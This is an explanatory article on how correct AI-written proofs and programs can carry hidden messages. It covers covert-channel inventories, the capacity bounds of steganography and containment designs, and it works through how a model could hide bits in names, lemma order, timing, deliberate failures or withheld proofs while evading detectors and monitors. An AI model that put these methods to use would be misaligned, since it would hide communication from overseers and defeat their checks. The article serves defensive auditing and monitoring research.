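# Hidden messages in verified AI outputs: how many bits a correct proof or program can carry, and how to remove them

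## What a correctness check guarantees and what it leaves open

A verified output is work by an AI system, usually a mathematical proof or a computer program, that a trusted program called the checker has accepted as meeting a written specification. The specification might be a theorem to prove or the conditions a program must meet. For most tasks the checker would accept many different outputs, which together form the valid set.

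A verified output can carry a hidden message whenever the AI system that makes it, the producer, chooses among more than one valid output. A correctness check establishes that the output is valid, but not why the producer chose it over the others. A receiver (a second model, a program or a training run) may be able to extract information from that choice.

This matters because, as of 2026, AI systems write much of the code that people deploy, as well as machine-checked proofs millions of lines long. No person could read it all, so the correctness check is often the main reason to trust it.

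### What Lean and a test suite establish

The best-known checker for mathematics is Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, calls it the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. To prove a theorem in Lean, a person or an AI system writes the statement and then a proof, usually as a series of commands called tactics. The tactics generate a proof term, a full derivation in Lean's logic, which a small program called the kernel checks. According to *The Lean Language Reference*, the official manual, the kernel only checks proof terms, so a bug in a tactic does not threaten the soundness of the system.

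If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem as written follows from Lean's axioms. A person still has to judge whether it is the theorem people have in mind. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement compiles, but Lean would reject any proof of it. Buzzard also looked at the roughly 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026. For about 38 of them, the code never states the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

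The whole procedure was applied to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, made with the AI model Claude and released on November 20, 2026. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no human-readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the formal statement, which comes from Lean's mathematical library Mathlib, is correct, that Alpöge's code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accept the proof. These findings settle whether the theorem is true, but not how Alpöge and Claude arrived at these 17 million lines rather than some other 17 million. Nobody has given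 a reason to suspect a hidden message in the proof, but all four checks would have had the same results if it contained one.

Lean's logic deliberately ignores differences between proofs of the same proposition. The Lean Language Reference's *Propositions* states that any two such proofs are "completely interchangeable" and that compiled code omits them. *Notes on Lean* offers the heuristic that proofs carry no information beyond the fact that the proposition holds. This is right and useful inside the logic, but two interchangeable proofs can still be different strings of characters, and anyone who opens the files can tell them apart.

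A test suite is a weaker checker. It runs a program on a fixed list of inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, so a pass covers only those inputs. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) describes a case from early 2026 in which a general-purpose AI system translated the C compression library zlib into Lean, checked that the translation passed the test suite, and then proved it correct for every possible input. Moving from tests to a proof shrinks the valid set by excluding programs that pass the tests but fail on other inputs. A great many correct programs remain. For instance, the specification of a sorting routine may require the output to contain the same items as the input list, in ascending order. Insertion sort and merge sort both meet this specification, and they still do if their variables are renamed or their helper functions are reordered.

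### Eight proofs, three bits

Suppose a theorem has exactly eight proofs that the checker accepts, and they differ in three independent ways: which of two lemmas comes first, which of two names a variable has, and which of two tactics closes the last step. The producer and receiver both have a list of these proofs, numbered 0 to 7. The producer delivers proof 5, the checker accepts it, and the receiver finds it on the list and reads 5, or 101 in binary. Those three bits can answer three yes-or-no questions unrelated to the theorem. The checker would have accepted any of the eight proofs, so the check does not limit which number the producer can send.

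If a checker would accept any of eight proofs of a theorem, the producer can hide a message in its choice of which one to deliver. The producer must be free to choose, and the receiver must be able to tell the proofs apart and know what each one stands for. If a rule outside the producer's control fixes the choice, the proof carries no hidden message. With all eight proofs freely usable, the channel's capacity, the most it can carry, is log₂ 8 = 3 bits per theorem, or 300 bits for a hundred such theorems.

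Real valid sets have far more than eight members. In March 2026 the company Math Inc. announced an AI-written Lean proof, about 500,000 lines long, of the sphere-packing theorem in 24 dimensions. Hales recounts that pruning later cut it to about 200,000 lines, so the theorem has at least two accepted proofs. Anyone can turn one accepted proof into another by adding a true lemma that the argument never uses, so the valid set is infinite unless length or form is limited.

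### The prisoners and the bill

The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons gave the standard picture of such a situation in 1984. Two accomplices in separate cells can communicate only through messages that the warden's agents carry. The warden allows the messages if he can read everything and it looks innocent, because he hopes to pass off a forged or altered message as genuine. The prisoners accept because they need to plan an escape, but they insist on being able to authenticate what they receive. Simmons asked how they could conspire in full view of the warden. In his solution, they hide their message in the authentication data itself, a method that cryptographers later studied mainly in digital signatures.

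Verified outputs fit the prisoners' problem if the producer and receiver are the two prisoners and the checker is the warden. But the checker does less than the warden, who reads each letter for signs of a plot. Lean's kernel, for example, tests only whether a derivation is valid.

The prisoners are practising steganography, which means hiding a message so that observers do not notice it exists. Cryptography, by contrast, hides only what a message says. In Quanta Magazine's *Secret Messages Can Hide in AI-Generated Media*, the cryptographer Christian Cachin says that once an adversary can detect a steganographic message, "the sender has lost the game". Cachin's formal criterion uses relative entropy to measure how far the probability distribution of ordinary outputs differs from that of outputs carrying a message. If the relative entropy is zero, no statistical analysis can reveal the message.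 Human writing cannot meet this criterion because nobody can model it exactly. But a language model draws its words from probabilities that the sender can compute, and in 2023 Christian Schroeder de Witt, Samuel Sokota and colleagues showed how to meet the criterion in practice with machine-generated text. An auditor who searches outputs for oddities may therefore miss a hidden message, so it is safer to start from what the producer was free to choose.

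Lampson (1973) described the same difficulty in computer security a decade before Simmons. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* asked how to run an untrusted program on confidential data without letting it pass the data to anyone except its caller. In one example, a customer gives data to a service program owned by someone else. The owner must get a copy of the bill, and the program can encode the customer's data in it. Lampson judged that restricting the form of bills could cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and that eliminating it would take more far-reaching measures.

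*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) considers a customer who can judge whether a bill is roughly plausible but not whether it is exactly right. The plausible bills are a valid set, and the customer is the checker. Suppose the customer can tell only that a fair bill lies somewhere from $100.00 to $110.23. That range holds 1,024 amounts, so a program free to choose any of them can send ten bits. Lampson proposed that the customer compute the bill from published specifications, with the service free to reject the job, as in industrial purchasing. Only one amount is then correct, so the program can't use the amount to send a message. Where full enforcement would take too many resources, he suggested limiting the channel's capacity and accepting some leakage.

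Lampson introduced the term "covert channel" in his note, but he kept it for things that nobody intended to transfer information, such as the load a program puts on a shared machine. He called the bill a "legitimate" channel that the program misuses. Later usage is wider, and Schroeder de Witt treats the bill as a covert channel too. In the wider sense, a covert channel is any way of passing information that the system's designers did not intend for communication. The choice among valid proofs is one, because the designers meant the file to convey a proof, not to pass other information through its variable names. Such a channel exists whether or not anyone uses it, and steganography is a way of using it unnoticed.

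### Four problems that look alike

Lampson also pointed out that a service that does its job badly leaves evidence in its wrong outputs, whereas one that leaks information generally leaves no sign. People who worry about AI-written proofs and programs are often thinking of wrong outputs or another problem, rather than leaks, so it helps to distinguish four problems.

A checker with a bug can accept a false output. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the error to a missing check in the kernel. A week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker, also accepted the file because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the report. *Lean Now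 Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes their further step in October, an additional checker called con-leche that Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. Work of this kind keeps false proofs out of the valid set, but the producer can still choose among the correct ones.

A correct output can also have a harmful effect. A program may meet every condition in its specification and still delete files, if the specification doesn't mention files. Lean proofs can do harm too, because Lean's tactics are code. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that building a determined attacker's files without protection can compromise the user's system, and it treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious. For high-risk cases it recommends a tool called comparator, which builds the proof inside a sandbox, exports it, and checks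 the export outside. Buzzard used a sandbox when Anthropic asked him to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The checks of the Riemann proof ran on an inert export, out of reach of any malicious code in the sources. These precautions limit what a file can do when it runs, but an inert export can still carry a hidden message, because it is one particular proof out of many and a receiver can read it.

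A deliberate message needs neither a false theorem nor dangerous code. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) models it as a composite signal,

Z = G(X, S, k, ξ).

Here X is the context in which the sender works, S is the payload to hide, k is a key that sender and receiver share, ξ is independent randomness, and G is the process that turns these into a single output Z. The paper is mainly about the reasoning that language models write before they answer, but a proof fits the same form, with the theorem as part of X. Changing S may produce a different proof, but both proofs are sound, so the person who wanted the theorem gets it either way.

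An unintended statistical trace can look much like a deliberate message from outside. A producer may have habits, such as favourite tactics or a usual order for its lemmas, and over thousands of outputs these can form a pattern that identifies the producer. Such a trace has no S and no k in the notation above, so a search for a code will fail, and evidence that the producer is not trying to communicate does not remove the pattern. The trace may also affect other models. In what researchers call subliminal learning, a model trained on another model's outputs acquires a trait not mentioned in them. Narrowing the producer's choices works against both deliberate messages and unintended traces, since both depend on the same freedom.

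### Two kinds of receiver

The receiver may be another model that reads the output now, such as an AI reviewer checking a proof or a coding agent continuing someone else's program. To extract a deliberate message, it needs to know how the message is encoded. The two models could agree on an encoding beforehand, but Schroeder de Witt argues that capable agents can do with less. Their shared knowledge of the world gives them Schelling points, which are options that both would choose without communicating because they stand out. If it is obvious to both models which fact about the confidential data matters most, the channel has to carry only the answer, which can be as short as one bit.

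The other kind of receiver is a future training run. Developers train theorem-proving models by reinforcement learning, in which the model earns a reward when the checker accepts its proof. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a Lean forum thread started by Rute (2025), members describe how a bug in an old version of Lean let false proofs into the published results of the model DeepSeek-Prover V2, and say this probably prompted calls for more robust checking in training. They were concerned about false proofs earning rewards, but rewarding a correct proof also makes everything about it more probable, including its names and the order of its lemmas. The sender and receiver need no agreement, because training on the proofs requires no key or decoding. Training may also happen months after the checker accepted the outputs, so an auditor who watches only the live traffic between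 models would miss it.

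## Listing everything the producing system can choose

An audit for hidden messages starts by listing every feature of the output and its delivery that the producer can influence. The list comes before any calculation of capacity, because the calculation covers only the choices on the list. It also has to go beyond the file that the checker reads, since the producer has some influence over when a proof arrives, how long it is, and whether one arrives at all.

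Computer security has had methods for this since the 1980s. In 1983 the US Department of Defense published criteria for evaluating secure computer systems, known as the Orange Book. A system for classified data had to stop a program that reads secret files from passing their contents to a program with a lower clearance. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) explains what the top three classes required. For class B2, developers had to search thoroughly for storage channels, in which one program changes something stored and another reads it. Class B3 added timing channels, in which one program affects how long something takes for another. For class A1, the highest, developers had to use formal methods in the search.

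Class A1 was for systems with formally verified designs. Their developers had to write a formal specification of the system's trusted part and show that it was consistent with a formal model of the security policy. The Orange Book still required them to search for covert channels, and it gave guidance on how fast a tolerable channel could be. Gligor notes that a formal specification leaves things out. In the only significant comparison of specification and code that he knew of, for a Honeywell system called SCOMP, much of the code had no counterpart in the specification. This included debugging and performance-monitoring code, which people considered irrelevant to security but which could contain storage channels. Similarly, a theorem statement in Lean doesn't specify the proof's variable names or comments.

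### The shared resource matrix

*Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (Kemmerer, 1983) offered a systematic replacement for the mostly ad hoc searches of the time. The analyst draws a table with a row for each attribute that more than one program can affect or observe, and a column for each system operation. The analyst marks a cell R if the operation reads the attribute and M if it modifies it.

Kemmerer's example is a small file system in which a program must lock a file before writing to it and open it before reading it. No program can lock a file while another has it open. The table below shows two of the attributes and four of the operations, with entries from a second step in brackets.

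| Attribute | Lock file | Unlock file | Open file | Ask whether file is locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the file is locked | R, M | R, M | R | R |
| Which programs have it open | R | (R) | R, M | (R) |

The first row contains a channel. A program with access to a secret can lock the file to signal 1 or leave it unlocked to signal 0, and a second program can check whether the file is locked. This check requires only write permission, so the second program can receive the signal even if it isn't allowed to read the file.

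In the second step, the analyst looks for attributes that can be read indirectly. For example, locking a file works only if nobody has it open, so a receiver can learn whether the file is open by trying to lock it and then checking whether it is locked. The sender can therefore send a message by opening the file or leaving it closed. The analyst keeps adding entries for indirect reads like this one until no new ones appear.

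The analyst then classifies each suspicious entry. In Gligor's version of the method, L marks a flow that the policy already allows, N one that yields no useful information, S one whose sender and receiver are the same, and P a potential channel. For every P, the analyst looks for a realistic way to use it, which according to Kemmerer takes "imagination and insight". The sender must be able to change the attribute, the receiver must be able to detect the change, and the two need some way to start and stay synchronized. Many candidates fail at this stage. With a different method, an automated flow tool run on SCOMP, analysts were left with 68 formulas they could not prove, and only 14 of these corresponded to covert channels.

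Kemmerer did not promise a complete list. He wrote that the matrix increases assurance without guaranteeing that the analyst has found every channel.

### What the seL4 proof covers

A mathematical proof can give a stronger guarantee for part of the list. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013), in *seL4*, proved that a small operating-system kernel, seL4, keeps information from flowing between parts of a machine except where its configuration allows it. The property they proved is a variant of noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982. Let X and Y be two users of a system, and let w be a sequence of inputs that ends with one from Y. Write Y(w) for the output that Y then receives, and w/X for the same sequence with all of X's inputs deleted. X does not interfere with Y if, for every such w,

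Y(w) = Y(w/X).

Y then sees the same thing whether or not X ever did anything, so X has no way to send Y a message.

The seL4 proof covers the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code. It rules out storage channels through memory, processor registers and the kernel's own data. It relies on the compiler, assembly code, boot code and hardware being correct, and on devices having no direct access to memory. It does not cover timing, because its formal model does not represent time explicitly. A program can make a system call just before its turn on the processor ends, which delays the next program's start. Programs can also slow each other down through a shared cache. Both of these timing channels existed in seL4 when the proof was published, and neither contradicts the theorem.

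The work revealed channels that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. For example, the kernel destroys an object when someone deletes the last access token for it. The effect of deleting a token therefore depends on whether another part of the system still has one, which can carry information. The team closed the channel by requiring a spare copy of each such token to be kept where no program can reach it.

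The proof also exposed places where the specification allowed several visible outcomes. An implementation could satisfy such a specification and still choose among those outcomes based on a secret. A producer can misuse a set of valid outputs in the same way. Murray and colleagues had to tighten the specification until it left no such choice visible to users, which took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months.

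Recent work on AI agents has similar limits. *Containment Verification* (2026) proves properties of the boundary through which an agent acts. Its model covers the agent's actions and their arguments, but not concurrency, side channels, timing or hardware. The method also leaves out anything that depends on interpreting the agent's output, such as whether a statement is deceptive.

### The inventory for an AI prover or coder

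For a model that writes proofs or programs, the inventory's operations include submitting a file, calling a tool and giving up. The table below lists what the producer can vary, who could notice, and how far a correctness check narrows the choice.

| Feature | What the producer can vary | Who can observe it | Limit set by the correctness check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Lemmas, tactics, algorithms | Anyone who reads the file | Must be valid |
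| Names | Variables, lemmas, helper functions | Anyone who reads the file | Only names that the specification fixes |
| Comments | Any text | Anyone who reads the source | None |
| Ordering | Lemmas, functions, fields in structured data | Anyone who reads the file | A lemma must precede its use |
| Metadata | File names, commit messages, timestamps | Users of the repository | Usually none |
| Tool arguments | Search terms, file paths, options | The tool's operator, readers of its logs | None |
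| Response time | When the answer arrives | Anyone with a clock | At most a deadline |
| Length | Size of the file, unused lemmas | Anyone who sees the size, even of an encrypted file | At most a size limit |
| Failure to answer | Whether to submit, and when to stop | Anyone who sees the job's status | None |
| Tasks solved | Which problems in a batch get answers | Anyone who sees the results | None |

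Each row can cover several finer choices. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) lists places where an agent's messages can carry hidden data, including invisible characters, look-alike letters from different alphabets, the number of spaces, the order of fields and the choice between synonyms. Metere works for a company that develops monitoring software of this kind, but the list is useful whether or not the company's product works. An auditor who writes only "comments" in the inventory could overlook most of these choices.

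The entries in the observer column depend on who receives the output. A model that reviews a proof as it arrives could observe the response time. A later training run normally uses only the text, unless someone has stored timings or tool logs with the training data. A feature that is harmless today can therefore become a channel if a developer starts saving it.

A sender can also combine rows. Gligor describes how a sender can use several covert channels as a group, and how the rates of channels used in parallel add up. An auditor should therefore not drop a row merely because it could carry little by itself.

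Failures belong in the inventory because they can carry information without any output. Gligor gives an example from Unix, where users cannot remove a directory that contains files. A user with a low clearance can try to remove a directory controlled by a program with a higher clearance. The attempt succeeds or fails depending on whether the program has put a file there, which gives the user one bit. An AI prover can similarly choose whether to submit a proof or report that it found none. As Metere notes, an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message.

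A system given a batch of tasks can also choose which ones to solve. Suppose a developer gives a prover a hundred conjectures and publishes a list of those it proved. The prover can change the list by withholding proofs it could have supplied, but it cannot add conjectures it is unable to prove. An outsider may not know which conjectures it can prove, and a deliberate failure looks the same as an honest one. Rewriting every published proof in an identical style would not change the list.

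A well-designed boundary can shorten the inventory. In *OEIS Open* (2026), a test of how many conjectures language models can prove, the model works in one isolated container and passes only a Lean source file to a second container, which compiles the proof. The model's tool arguments and scratch files should therefore not reach the second container, but the file still carries the model's choices of names, comments, ordering and length. Since Lean source can run code during compilation, an auditor should also list anything that code could affect in the second container, such as how long compilation takes or which messages it prints.

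*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter boundary for agents. The agent has no direct access to files or networks and can only submit structured requests that match a declared task. The paper still lists as threats how often the agent makes requests, how large its outputs are, when they arrive and whether a given interface is present. The proposed system pads messages to standard sizes and paces their release to reduce these channels.

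### A Lean specification as the boundary

Another proposal is to let an AI system affect the world only through code that it has proved correct. In *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, the specification is the interface between the AI and everyone else. The people in charge write it, and no output leaves containment without a proof that it meets the specification.

A small prototype called formal confinement implements the idea in Lean. The user writes a precondition, which states what holds before the program runs, and a postcondition, which states what must hold afterwards. The AI then writes a program in Imp, a minimal textbook language, and a Lean proof that the program meets this specification. If Lean accepts the proof, the program may leave the box. The developers measured the extra effort of proving a program correct, which they call the verification burden, at 1.5 to 4.2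 times the effort of writing it.

The setting is very narrow, because Imp has variables, conditions and loops but no way to open a file, use a network or call an outside service. Lampson's rules require a confined program to call only other confined programs and to let its caller control whatever it feeds into covert channels. The developers say that they meet these rules with almost no extra work because their language allows so little. The approach suits pure functions, which only compute a result from their inputs. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* treats programs with outside effects as a distant goal, and accepts that a very capable AI could probably still escape through side channels.

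Even in Imp, the auditor must list more than the choice among correct programs. Suppose the postcondition requires the variable z to end up as the larger of x and y. A program may use a fourth variable for scratch work, and the postcondition does not limit its final value. If the box reports only z, the fourth variable's value stays inside the box. If the box reports all the variables, the AI can set the fourth to any number and the proof will still be correct.

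### Recording everything that enters and leaves a cluster

The physical boundary also matters, because a producer might send information by a route that the software boundary does not cover. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a device that would sit on every data link between an AI cluster and the outside world. They designed it for international agreements on AI, where inspectors want evidence that a cluster's operator is not running undeclared work. The suspected sender is the operator rather than the model, but a model's outputs would leave by the same links.

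The device first cleans each data packet. Some header fields can take almost any value, so the device overwrites them with random numbers. The operator and inspector generate these numbers together, each committing to a value before seeing the other's, so that neither controls the result. The device also sets padding to zero, holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.

It then computes a hash of the contents, a short fingerprint that would change if the data did, and sends only the hash to the inspector. The inspector can later demand the data behind any hash. A secure facility checks that the data matches the hash and re-runs the computation that supposedly produced the data. The inspector never has to see the operator's private data, and the operator cannot swap in a different record later.

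This produces a faithful record of the traffic, including any message hidden in a proof. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that model outputs could still carry about 0.1 bits per token (a word or piece of a word) after the re-run, because small numerical differences between runs force the inspector to tolerate some deviation. For a cluster of 200,000 processors at full load, with the operator controlling every output, this comes to about 40 megabits per second, enough to get a one-terabyte model out in under three days. The estimate is a worst case, and the team had not yet tested the device in practice.

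Failures are a much smaller channel. An operator could hide information in the point where a response stops by cutting it off and blaming a hardware fault. With responses of up to 8,000 tokens, each fake fault could carry about 13 bits. The team expects about 96 real faults a day in a cluster of this size, so an operator who stayed near the normal rate could send about one kilobit a day.

All of this assumes that information can leave the cluster only through the monitored links. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys other routes, including radio waves, sound, power lines, cooling water and hidden optical fibre. Many would need secret hardware inside the cluster, but some would not. Researchers have sent 1 kilobit per second through power lines by using software to vary a processor's power consumption. Others used ordinary memory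 chips as a radio transmitter and sent 100 kilobits per second through 15 centimetres of concrete.

Someone outside would still have to pick up the signal, so an inventory should list possible receivers as well as transmitters. Based on a three-week literature survey, MIRI expects that shielding, jamming and inspections could limit such channels to a few kilobits per second, for less than 1% of the cluster's cost.

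### When a fixed field turns out to be free

The most damaging mistake in an inventory is to mark a feature as fixed when the producer can change it, because nobody will then measure or restrict it. One cause is relying on documentation. Gligor compares two analyses of Secure Xenix, a Unix-like system, one based on its reference manuals and the other on its source code. Analysts using the manuals missed about half of the operations that could affect or reveal one internal variable, and a third of those for another. An auditor of an AI prover runs the same risk by relying on a description of the submission system without reading its code.

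A feature that is fixed within one stream of data may still be open to choice across several. A network protocol numbers the packets within each connection, which fixes their order, but an operator who controls thousands of connections can choose how to interleave their packets. Cankaya and colleagues found that this choice could carry far more hidden data than the number of packets sent in each interval, which they had estimated earlier in their analysis could carry about 19 bits per hundredth of a second. Their remedy is for the device to impose a standard order on the connections and a fixed number of packets for each.

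Encryption keys are a less obvious choice. If a cluster encrypts its internal traffic, the device records encrypted data, and the operator stores the keys so that the inspector can have it decrypted later. Every message then decrypts to exactly the declared text. But if the operator chose the keys, it also influenced the encrypted data that left the building, and someone outside could read a hidden message in that data. Generating keys by a predictable rule would remove the operator's choice but could let attackers guess the keys. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that the operator and inspector generate the keys jointly, as they do the random header values.

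## Calculating how many bits the valid choices can carry

An auditor who has listed the producer's choices can calculate how much information they could carry. If the producer only has to satisfy the checker, it can choose freely among all valid outputs. If someone also compares its outputs with an honest producer's, it has to choose roughly as an honest producer would, which usually leaves far fewer bits.

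### When the output only has to be valid

Suppose the producer wants to send one of M messages in a single output, and the receiver must always read it correctly. Whatever the code, the receiver turns each output into one message. Different messages therefore need different outputs, and there must be at least M valid ones. A message of k bits has 2ᵏ possible values, so if |V| is the size of the valid set,

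k ≤ log₂ |V|.

By this calculation, a choice among eight valid proofs can carry at most three bits. This bound holds for any encoding, any key and any amount of computing power, so it is the safest one an auditor can use.

If a theorem has eight valid proofs and declining to answer is also allowed, the producer has nine options, so the capacity rises from 3 bits to log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. A hundred such theorems could then carry about 317 bits instead of 300.

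Tolerating errors gains the producer almost nothing. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, study how an attacker could smuggle a model's weights out in its answers, and they restate a standard result about noisy messages. If each output carries at most C bits, then n outputs can convey one of q equally likely values with error probability ε only if

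nC ≥ log₂ q − h(ε) − ε log₂(q − 1).

Here h(ε) is the uncertainty, in bits, of a yes-or-no event with probability ε. If each proof carries three bits, a producer needs 43 proofs to send a 128-bit encryption key, even if a 1% chance that the key arrives wrong is acceptable.

Even when nobody can count the valid outputs, the file's size limits how many bits it can carry. A one-megabyte file can carry at most eight million bits. This limit is usually too loose to be useful.

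### When the output must also look honest

Let D be the honest distribution, meaning the probability with which an honest producer would deliver each valid output for the task. Its entropy,

H(D) = Σ D(x) log₂ (1/D(x)),

measures how unpredictable the output is. If an honest producer delivers each of the eight proofs equally often, the entropy is three bits. If it delivers one of them 93% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, the entropy is only about 0.56 bits.

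A hidden message that is both perfectly secret and perfectly reliable cannot exceed this entropy. Perfect secrecy means that the outputs follow D exactly, so no test can tell them from honest ones. Perfect reliability means that a receiver with the key always recovers the message. Let M be the message, K the key and C the output. Then

H(M) = H(M | K) ≤ H(C | K) ≤ H(C) = H(D).

The first step holds because the message is independent of the key. The second holds because the output and the key together determine the message, so once the key is known, the message can't be more uncertain than the output. The third holds because knowing the key can't increase uncertainty about the output, and the last follows from perfect secrecy. Rinberg and colleagues derive the same limit, rounded up to a whole bit, from Claude Shannon's source coding theorem.

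The limit is an average. In the 93% example, the producer has to deliver the common proof 93 times in 100 and conveys very little each time.

Ryabko and Ryabko (2008), in *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems*, describe perfectly secret systems whose rate approaches the limit, which is the entropy of the ordinary messages. They also prove that for some sources, any program that hides messages at a steady rate must be exponentially long, which makes this impractical.

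Real senders may fall short of perfect secrecy, and Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, measures by how much. Let P_C be the distribution of honest outputs and P_S the distribution of outputs that carry messages. The relative entropy between them is

D(P_C ‖ P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂ (P_C(x)/P_S(x)).

The relative entropy is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In the 93% example, if a producer starts using all eight proofs equally often, its capacity rises from 0.56 bits to 3. Its exposure, measured by the relative entropy, becomes 2.44 bits, which equals the gain in capacity.

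Relative entropy limits how well any inspector can detect a hidden message. If it equals ε bits, an inspector who never raises a false alarm must miss the message with probability at least 2^(−ε). At ε = 0.01, the inspector misses at least 99.3% of messages. But relative entropy adds up over independent outputs, so after a thousand of them it reaches 10 bits and the minimum miss rate falls to about 0.1%.

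A detector's miss rate doesn't measure capacity, though, and an auditor needs to know both. *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (2008) says that detection research had focused on false alarms and missed messages, while very little was known about how much information got past the detectors.

Cachin's measure allows the inspector unlimited computing power. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) defines secrecy against inspectors with limited resources. The inspector can draw samples of honest output, then queries an unknown source. The source is either the hidden-message system, which hides messages the inspector picks, or an honest producer, which delivers outputs of the same length. The inspector's advantage is the difference between its probabilities of answering "hidden message" in the two cases. The system is secure if no inspector within stated limits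 on time and queries has an advantage above a small ε.

Hopper and colleagues prove that such systems exist if one-way functions do. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on their existence. Their proof also requires that the most probable next block of output always have a probability below one half. The 93% producer fails this condition on a single proof but meets it if the sender treats ten proofs as one block, since 0.93¹⁰ is about 0.48. So an auditor can't count on any practical statistical test to find the message.

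The computational definition also weakens the entropy limit. Suppose an honest producer puts a 256-bit identifier in every file and generates it from a secret 128-bit seed, so the identifier has at most 128 bits of entropy. But if the generator is good, nobody without the seed can tell the identifier from 256 random bits, so a dishonest producer could put a 256-bit message there. For a field that looks random, the auditor should count its length in bits rather than its entropy.

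### Picking one of N candidates

Many AI provers generate a batch of candidate proofs and deliver one that passes. Suppose the generator is trustworthy and an untrusted program only picks which candidate to deliver. If it picks from N candidates, it can convey at most log₂ N bits, provided the candidates don't depend on the message. Even a receiver who saw the whole batch would learn only which of the N candidates the program picked, and a receiver who sees just the delivered proof can't learn more than that.

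Sending more bits this way takes exponentially more samples. Dedić, Itkis and colleagues (2008), in *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography*, consider a sender that can sample ordinary outputs but knows almost nothing else about their distribution. To send w bits per output, it needs about 2ʷ samples for each output. Hiding ten bits in a proof therefore takes about a thousand candidate proofs, and hiding twenty takes about a million. Dedić and colleagues prove that no such sender can do much better. Their upper and lower bounds differ by less than 2.5 bits per output, and they suspect that a tighter proof would narrow this gap.

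An auditor should apply log₂ N only where the untrusted part does nothing except pick one of N candidates. A program that picks between two continuations at each of 100 steps generates only 200 continuations, but it can send 100 bits, while log₂ 200 is about 7.6. A language model that writes the proof itself has even more freedom, because it can compute its own probabilities and doesn't need to sample blindly.

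### The square root law

If a sender has an imperfect model of normal output, each output it alters is slightly wrong, and the errors accumulate until an inspector notices. Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, proves this for a simple case. Take n independent yes-or-no choices, of which the sender uses m for its message. Ordinary choices are "yes" with probability p, and choices used for the message are "yes" with a different probability q. For large enough n, an inspector can detect the message as reliably as desired if m grows faster than √n, but no detector does much better than guessing if m grows more slowly than √n.

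Suppose a proof contains 10,000 choices between two tactics, and an honest producer takes the first tactic half the time. The expected number of first-tactic choices is 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. If a sender uses 1,000 of the choices and takes the first tactic in 60% of those, the expected number rises by 100, or two standard deviations. With a million choices, the standard deviation is 500, so the sender can use 10,000 of them for the same two-standard-deviation rise. A hundredfold increase in available choices therefore lets the sender use only ten times as many.

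The law also holds under some more realistic assumptions. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (Filler, Ker and Fridrich, 2009) proves it for data in which each element depends on the one before, provided the sender's changes are independent of each other. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (Ker, Pevný and colleagues, 2008) tested three hiding methods against four detectors on digital images and found close agreement with the law. *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), a review of the field, also states the law for whole images, where a sender of n images has to keep the total message length proportional to √n to avoid near-certain detection.

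In Ker's model, the square root law protects the sender and receiver only if they share a secret key at least proportional in length to the message. Two models with only a short shared secret would be easier to catch.

Still, √n is not a safe upper bound on an AI producer's messages. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) notes that some models of steganography allow messages that grow in proportion to n. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) gives one reason: a sender that can write the ordinary-looking material itself can exceed the √n limit. A language model writes that material and has access to its own probabilities. The law is more relevant when a producer has to imitate somebody else, such as an older model or a human programmer. Even then, the inspector needs a good model of normal output, and the law does not specify the constant in front of √n.

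### A sample proof

The table below uses an invented proof with ten lemmas that can come in any order, 40 names with 16 options each, 100 steps at which either of two tactics works, and four possible overall strategies. The third column gives the capacity if the output only has to be valid. The last two columns describe the habits of an honest producer, also invented, and give their entropy.

| Feature | Valid options | Bits if only validity matters | Honest producer's habit | Bits if it must look honest |
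|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of lemmas | 10! = 3,628,800 | 21.8 | Natural order 90% of the time, otherwise a random one | 2.6 |
| Names | 16⁴⁰ | 160 | Favourite name 85% of the time, each other 1% | 47.8 |
| Tactics | 2¹⁰⁰ | 100 | Favourite tactic 90% of the time | 46.9 |
| Strategy | 4 | 2 | Favourite strategy 97% of the time, each other 1% | 0.2 |
| Total | | about 284 | | about 98 |

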